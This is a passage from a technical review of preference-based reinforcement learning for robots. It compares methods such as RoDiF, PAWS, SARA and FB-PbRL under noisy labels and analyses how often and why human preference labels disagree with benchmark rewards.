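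| Wrong labels | Wrong side, β = 1 | Wrong side, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 15.5% |

A reward model trained on the same labels would also predict 0.9, but a policy that maximised its reward would always go left. Compressing the scores therefore does more harm when they are also the action probabilities. DPO has no critic, which is an advantage when a reward is wrong because the error isn't carried back to earlier states. Without a critic, however, DPO also learns little from correct labels about actions whose benefits come much later.

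Among other direct methods, contrastive preference learning (CPL) compares the total log-probabilities of the actions in two segments. Inverse preference learning (IPL) fits the labels with a function that estimates long-term value. DPPO trains a network to predict the teacher's preferences, uses it to label a large store of unlabelled segments, and then moves the policy towards the segments the network predicts the teacher would prefer. A mistake the network learns can therefore spread to many pairs, as with the labels SURF generates itself.

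Skipping the reward model doesn't help a method learn more from the same labels. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on ten Meta-world tasks, using labels derived from a well-trained policy with no added errors. The table shows average success rates. P-IQL learns scores for single steps and then trains a policy offline. PAWS also learns scores, but uses a segment's total score to set how strongly the policy imitates that segment.

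| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| IPL | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| PAWS | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 50 labels, CPL and IPL did no better than behaviour cloning. On Door Open, with 50 labels from each of ten people, CPL succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 74% for behaviour cloning and 86% for PAWS. DPPO reached only 9% on Sweep Into with 500 labels, because it had no unlabelled segments to use in this test. PAWS relies mostly on the highest-scoring segments, so a bad segment among them could do considerable harm, but Taranovic and colleagues did not test PAWS with reversed labels.

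### RoDiF: tuning diffusion policies

A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action by removing noise in several small steps. Such policies usually learn by imitation and can reproduce several ways of doing a task. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses preference labels to steer these policies towards one of those ways, even if some labels are wrong.

RoDiF treats the whole chain of denoising steps as one action. Each step has a known probability, so the log-probability of the chain is a sum over the steps, and the DPO formula applies. The labels compare whole trajectories, but RoDiF assumes that each action in the preferred trajectory is better than the action at the same moment in the other one. That won't always be true, so even a correct label can produce some wrong comparisons between actions.

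To limit the effect of wrong labels, RoDiF borrows the voting idea from hypothesis space batch cutting (HSBC), which Xie and Jin had developed earlier with colleagues. Each of the $n$ comparisons between actions gives the policy a vote $q_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the DPO prediction above. With the settings in the experiments, the loss is approximately

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\sum_i q_i - (1-\gamma)\,n\right),$$

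where γ is an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels. The pull of one comparison is then

$$q_i(1-q_i)\times\left[1-\sigma\!\left(\sum_j q_j-(1-\gamma)\,n\right)\right].$$

The first part is the pull of the mean absolute error (MAE), which is weak for labels that the policy strongly contradicts. The bracketed part is the same for all comparisons. It stays close to 1 while the vote total is well below $(1-\gamma)n$ and falls towards 0 once the total is well above it. In effect, RoDiF trains with MAE and stops when the policy agrees with enough labels.

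Suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons have wrong labels and γ = 0.3. Before tuning, the policy equals the reference, so every vote is 0.5 and the total is 500. A policy that agreed with all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones would get 800 votes, so it can pass the threshold of 700 without learning any mistakes. With γ = 0.8, the threshold would be 200, which the starting total already exceeds, so training would stop almost immediately. This probably explains why performance fell at γ = 0.8 in a test with 20% wrong labels.

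Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated robot-arm tasks. In Avoid, for example, the preferred trajectories pass the obstacles on the left, and in Stacking they follow a particular order of colours. Each cell shows the success rate followed by alignment, the share of trajectories that do the task in the preferred way.

| Task | Before tuning | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
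| Avoid | 78% / 20% | 88% / 88% | 86% / 86% | 84% / 84% |
| Pushing | 58% / 20% | 53% / 68% | 56% / 75% | 54% / 66% |
| Sorting | 82% / 23% | 84% / 38% | 79% / 34% | 84% / 33% |
| Aligning | 5% / 82% | 12% / 90% | 8% / 89% | 8% / 86% |
| Stacking | 23% / 26% | 29% / 52% | 25% / 43% | 27% / 41% |

With 30% of the labels wrong, RoDiF kept most of its gain in alignment on Avoid and Pushing, and more than half on the other three tasks. Success rates on Pushing fell after tuning, although the paper describes success rates as slightly higher. The success rates on Aligning and Stacking are imprecise because each evaluation used only 20 attempts.

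Ordinary DPO matched RoDiF when all labels were correct but fell behind as the error rate rose. RoDiF's advantage over CPO, a variant of DPO that also imitates preferred behaviour, depends less on wrong labels. In a comparison whose RoDiF scores match those on Avoid, CPO's alignment was 69% with correct labels and 71% with 30% wrong. RoDiF aligned the policy better at every error rate, but CPO was at least as stable.

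Vatsa and colleagues built their dataset in a way that makes the errors easier to overcome. On Avoid, they paired each of 20 preferred trajectories with each of 20 others, so each trajectory appears in 20 comparisons. They then reversed some of the 400 labels. At an error rate of 30%, only about 2% of trajectories would have more wrong labels than correct ones. If each segment in a robot dataset appears in only one comparison, no other labels for that segment can offset an error.

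On Avoid and Pushing, γ also depended on the true error rate: 0 for correct labels, 0.3 for 20% errors and 0.4 for 30%. The other three tasks used 0.45 throughout, which is closer to what someone who doesn't know the error rate could do.

### Learning from sets of preferred segments

SARA, the method of Rajaram and colleagues, puts all preferred segments in one set and all rejected segments in another, and trains a network to summarise each set as a vector. It then bases the reward on how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the summary of the preferred set, rather than trying to reproduce individual comparisons. If 20% of the labels are wrong, 80% of the segments in the preferred set still belong there.

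Splitting up the pairs loses information even when every label is correct. If segments A, B, C and D are ranked from best to worst, and the teacher compares A with B and C with D, then C ends up in the preferred set and B in the rejected set, although B is better than C. SARA therefore always learns from mixed sets, which may be why a few more misplaced segments do little harm.

Rajaram and colleagues added errors to human preference labels. SARA's returns stayed stable with up to 20% added errors, while some other methods lost as much as 73% of their returns on particular datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. The total error rates were probably higher than the added ones, because people had already made some mistakes. If 15% of the original labels were wrong, reversing 20% of all labels at random would raise the total to 29%.

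### FB-PbRL and DPPO under noise

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FB-PbRL, which learns most of what it needs before it uses any labels. From recorded movement alone, it learns to represent each state as a vector and to predict which states will follow an action. A task is a direction $z$ in this vector space, and states further in that direction have a higher reward. FB-PbRL then uses the labels to find $z$.

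This could limit the effect of wrong labels in two ways. First, the direction has at most a few hundred numbers, far fewer than the weights in a reward network, so it is less able to memorise individual mistakes. Second, the loss compares cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so the gap between two segments never exceeds 2 and the predicted preference never exceeds 0.88. The gradient from a wrong label is therefore at most about 7 times as large as that from a correct label on the same pair, compared with 99 times for a reward model that predicts 0.99. However, the full method also uses the labels to adjust the network that describes the states, so it can fit mistakes more easily than the direction alone could.

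Yang and colleagues tested the method on recordings of unguided exploration, where copying the recorded behaviour earns little reward. They avoided D4RL, a popular collection of recordings, because offline algorithms can perform well on some of its datasets even with wrong rewards, a problem called the survival instinct. Testing on such data can make a method look more robust to wrong labels than it is.

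With 2,000 labels and no added errors, FB-PbRL averaged a return of 847 over four Quadruped tasks and 763 over four Walker tasks, compared with 309 and 242 for DPPO. As the share of altered labels rose to 20%, FB-PbRL's return on Quadruped declined gradually but stayed above every competing method's. On Walker, its return hardly changed at lower error rates and dropped visibly at 20%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for the mistake teacher. The main text describes the altered labels as flipped, but according to the appendix, an altered strict preference becomes either its opposite or a tie. If both are equally likely, altering 20% of strict labels reverses only 10% of them.

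A further test on Quadruped was meant to help explain results with human labels on a robot-hand task. Both FB-PbRL and DPPO got worse as the share of altered labels approached 50%, and FB-PbRL's lead shrank. The lead could shrink even if the two methods were equally robust. For example, if both lost half their return, it would fall from 538 to 269. If the appendix's rule also applies here, the labels still contain useful information at 50%, since about half the strict labels would be correct and only a quarter reversed.

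## How often real people err and what an error is

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that, because of the cost, most robotics research on human preferences involves people only in a few qualitative tests, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. When researchers compared human labels with a benchmark's reward, the two disagreed on 13% to 60% of pairs, though these disagreements may not all be errors.

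### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME, their label-filtering method, with five students who had no background in robotics. The students had to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. They knew the goal but got no other guidance.

RIME and PEBBLE trained at the same time and paused whenever they needed labels. The researchers mixed the pairs from both methods, so the students couldn't tell which method had produced a clip. Each training run used 100 labels from one student, in sessions of ten. Labelling took about five minutes in total, or at most three seconds per pair.

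Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts wrote for the backflip. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

Uniform noise can hardly explain this result. By the earlier formula, 100 labels with an error rate of 40% are equivalent to about four perfect ones. RIME did poorly on Walker with random errors at that rate, even when it had ten times as many labels. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues used 900 of their own labels to teach Hopper to backflip in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017).

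The students may have disagreed with the reward mainly on pairs with similar rewards. Disagreement sampling tends to select such pairs, and a wrong label on them does little harm. The students may also have had their own idea of a good backflip, which the robot could learn just as well. A single overall error rate can't distinguish these explanations, but an error rate for each size of reward gap would help.

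### When most labels contradict the reward

Yang and colleagues found even more disagreement in two sets of human labels for Adroit, a simulated hand that has to turn a pen to a target orientation. The ground-truth reward contradicted 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other. They call the labels exceptionally noisy and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance in these tasks.

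Random mistakes alone can't produce such rates. Someone who shares the benchmark's standard and makes mistakes on fewer than half of the pairs will agree with the reward on more than half. Someone who guesses every time will be wrong half the time on average. In a sample of 100 labels, guessing would produce at least 60 contradictions about once in 35 tries, and at least 55 about once in five. With 1,000 labels, guessing would be very unlikely to produce even a 55% rate.

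There are two technical explanations to rule out first. Counting ties as contradictions can push the rate above one half even when fewer than half of the labels are reversed. For example, 40% agreement, 30% ties and 30% reversed labels would give a rate of 60%. Mixing up which number in the data file stands for the first segment would also turn a true rate of 40% into 60%. If neither happened, people were probably judging something that the reward measures badly or not at all.

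The robots' scores don't establish whether the labels were useful despite contradicting the reward. Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, presumably on the usual scale where an expert scores about 100. But for the pen tasks, the training also included a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so imitation could account for much of the score. Another method, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to its need for segments that appear in several comparisons.

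### Slips and different standards

A label can contradict the reward for two reasons. The person may slip, for example by pressing the wrong key or missing a detail, and give an answer they would correct on a second look. Or they may answer as they intended but judge by a different standard.

Let $s$ be the probability of a slip, and let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the person's own standard agrees with the benchmark. If slips are equally likely on all pairs, the share of labels that contradict the reward is

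$$d = a\,s + (1-a)(1-s).$$

The first term counts slips on pairs where the two standards agree, and the second counts intended answers on pairs where they differ. The table shows how often the standards would have to agree to produce the rates found for Hopper and for one of the Adroit datasets.

| Slip rate | Agreement between standards if $d$ = 40% | Agreement if $d$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% |
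| 10% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 33% |
| 30% | 75% | 25% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |

The Hopper figure could therefore equally well come from a student who shares the experts' standard but makes mistakes on 40% of pairs, or from one who makes no mistakes but judges by a different standard and so disagrees with the experts on 40% of pairs.

Filters and extra labels can reduce the harm from random mistakes. But if a person judges by a different standard from the benchmark's reward, extra labels from that person teach the robot their standard more accurately. The robot may then score poorly on the benchmark even though it learned what the person wanted.

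Asking the same question twice would help separate the two without needing a ground-truth reward. If slips are independent, the answers differ with probability $2s(1-s)$, which is 18% for a slip rate of 10% and 48% for a slip rate of 40%.

### What people may be judging

A person may judge the quality of the robot's decisions, while an oracle adds up the rewards in the clip. Taranovic and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who found that regret describes human preferences better than summed reward does. Regret measures how much the robot lost by not acting as well as possible.

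The calculation uses the advantage $A^*(s,a)$, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return still attainable from state $s$. If every action has a certain outcome and later rewards count in full, the advantages in a segment add up to

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}}).$$

Regret is the same number with the opposite sign. Suppose a robot arm starts far from a button and moves straight towards it in one clip, and starts beside the button and drifts away in another.

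| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return possible at the start | Best return possible at the end | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves straight towards the button | 20 | 300 | 280 | 0 |
| Drifts away from the button | 60 | 400 | 310 | −30 |

Suppose one clip shows a robot arm drifting and another shows an arm moving towards a button. If the first clip has the higher total reward, an oracle prefers it. A person who judges the arms' decisions prefers the second, and the benchmark counts that answer as an error. Such pairs can easily arise because the two clips in a comparison usually begin in different states.

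Labels that reward progress can even be better for training than the benchmark's own reward. In Enduro, a driving game, Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars. The resulting policy outperformed one trained on the game's score with the same kind of learning algorithm. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels led to better results than an oracle's, probably because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was "standing upright".

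Short clips can also be hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. With human labels, the program never learned to pass the first level of the game Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

Unclear instructions are another possible cause. The students in the Hopper test had to decide whether height, speed or a clean landing mattered most. This explanation is weaker for the datasets that Rajaram and colleagues used, which include Adroit, because they report that the criteria given to the labellers closely match the benchmark rewards. On Hopper, for example, both the instructions and the reward favour speed and stability. But labellers can agree on the criteria and still weigh them differently.

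*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot puts toast on a plate. In one recording, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Neither recording is clearly better overall. When annotators could name their own criteria for this task, they used 41 different labels, covering qualities such as speed, cleanliness and smoothness.

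People's standards may also shift as the robot improves. In a shorts-folding task, people first judged mostly whether the robot made each fold at all, then later focused more on wrinkles and alignment. Early and late labels can therefore conflict even if neither is a mistake.

### Human and scripted labels on the same tasks

The most direct comparison of human and oracle labels is still by Christiano and colleagues. They trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human labels and with 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels. Contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description labelled six of the tasks, and an author labelled the other two.

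Human labels were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as the oracle's, except on Ant, where they were more efficient. At half the efficiency, 700 human labels are as useful as 350 perfect ones. By the earlier formula, uniform noise would reduce efficiency by the same amount at an error rate of about 15%. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the oracle's or slightly worse, and often matched the performance of 40% fewer oracle labels, which corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. These error rates are inferred from the loss in efficiency and don't measure how often people contradicted the reward. They are also rough, because each human result comes from a single run.

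B-Pref's mistake teacher, which has an error rate of 10%, thus reasonably approximates the average loss in performance from human labels in those experiments. But people's errors may be distributed differently from the mistake teacher's, and they may reduce some methods' performance more than others'.

Later work with fixed datasets shows that the effect depends on the method. *Preference Transformer* (2023) introduced a reward model that accounts for a segment's history. The baseline methods did better with scripted labels than with human labels on some easy tasks, such as locomotion. The paper concludes that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

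*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which introduced DPPO, found a difference in the opposite direction. CQL, an offline learning algorithm, performed much worse when the Preference Transformer's rewards came from scripted labels than when they came from human ones. DPPO gave similar results with both kinds of label, as did the Preference Transformer with another algorithm, IQL.

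Ten people from outside the research team labelled clips for Taranovic and colleagues. Each watched 50 pairs of videos per task, side by side, and had to choose one video from each pair. Each of the ten training runs used a different person's labels. The table compares the success rates of these runs with those from 50 scripted labels.

| Method | Button Press, scripted | Button Press, human | Door Open, scripted | Door Open, human |
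|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 69% | 45% | 48% | 74% |
| P-IQL | 72% | 53% | 52% | 64% |
| CPL | 70% | 48% | 36% | 56% |
| Preference Transformer | 71% | 55% | 62% | 77% |
| PAWS | 82% | 56% | 65% | 86% |

With human labels, every method did worse on Button Press and better on Door Open. Behaviour cloning learns no reward from the labels, yet its results changed by about as much as those of the other methods. The recorded segments therefore probably differed between the two experiments, so the change is weak evidence about the quality of human labels.

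The methods' leads over behaviour cloning are more informative. PAWS led by 13 and 17 percentage points with scripted labels and by about 12 points on both tasks with human labels. P-IQL led slightly on Door Open with scripted labels but trailed by about 10 points with human labels. The best method stayed ahead, but results with scripted labels didn't reliably predict how the others would rank with human labels.

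### Reducing errors at the source

Clearer pairs can greatly reduce disagreement. They raised the share of human answers that matched the reward from 67% to 87% in the earlier experiment by Mu and colleagues. By the formula for uniform noise, 100 labels would then be worth about 55 perfect ones instead of about 12. The real gain is probably smaller, because the reward model often learns less from an obvious comparison.

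*CRED* (2026) tested a way of choosing better questions in a user study. The participants' instructions defined a ground-truth reward. In a navigation task, for example, participants were told that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. In a tabletop task, the rewards learned from CRED's questions had a median correlation of 0.97 with the instructed reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other ways of choosing questions. The study did not measure the accuracy of single answers, so CRED's questions may have been more informative without being easier to answer.

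Another option is to let people skip pairs they can't judge. Christiano and colleagues allowed this and left the skipped pairs out of the training data. Suppose a person labels 100 pairs, half of them easy and half hard, and errs on 5% of the easy pairs and 40% of the hard ones. The overall error rate is 22.5%, and the 100 labels are worth about 30 perfect ones if the program treats them all alike. If the person skips the hard half, the remaining 50 labels are worth about 40 perfect ones. Skipping therefore helps in this example even though it halves the number of labels. However, it depends on people recognising which pairs are hard, and they still have to watch the pairs they skip.

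Asking twice and keeping only consistent answers gives cleaner labels but fewer of them. With a slip rate of 20%, the two answers agree on 68% of pairs, and about 6% of the labels kept are wrong. But 100 answers then cover only 50 pairs and leave 34 labels, worth about 26 perfect ones. One answer on each of 100 different pairs would be worth 36. As with several annotators per pair, spreading the answers out is more efficient by this measure, though repeating a small sample would give an estimate of the slip rate for few extra answers. Neither approach corrects errors that come from judging by a different standard, because the person will give the same answer again.

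Torne and colleagues instead ask for a separate judgement on each criterion. In the toast task, annotators gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, or about five per pair. Each judgement took a little over half as long as a single overall preference, because the annotator watched the videos only once for all five. Labelling a pair therefore took about 2.7 times as long as it would with a single overall preference.

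In a simulated task where a robot must place two objects in the right order, separate judgements on 70 pairs led to a success rate of 84%. Overall preferences led to 73% with the same number of pairs and 79% with 350 pairs. Each method had only three runs, so these differences could be due to chance. Separate judgements had a much larger lead on four tasks with a real robot, averaging 38 percentage points over the next best method. The study didn't measure errors, so the gain may come from more detailed answers rather than more accurate ones.

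### From simulated teachers to people

In several small tests, methods with large advantages in simulation also did better with labels from people. RIME beat PEBBLE with the students' labels, and PAWS stayed ahead with labels from ten people. *Residual Reward Models* tests a method that adds a learned correction to a rough hand-written reward. With 400 labels from five volunteers on Window Open, the method learned faster than PEBBLE, as it had with simulated labels on other tasks.

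The Window Open test probably makes human labels look closer to the benchmark than they would normally be. The screen showed each segment's total reward as a reference, and the volunteers had to avoid ties. An unsure volunteer could therefore choose the segment with the higher total, a number that doesn't exist in ordinary use.

Simulated results are a poor guide to how well a robot will perform with a given set of human labels. RIME, for example, did poorly in simulation with 40% random errors but succeeded at the backflip with human labels. Cheng and colleagues say researchers still need noise models that are closer to real human errors.

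It would also be risky to use a disagreement rate to set the share of labels that a method such as ADT or TREND drops. A filter set to match the 60% disagreement in the Adroit labels would discard most of the data. If the disagreement arises because people judge by a different standard, many of the discarded labels would be answers they meant to give.
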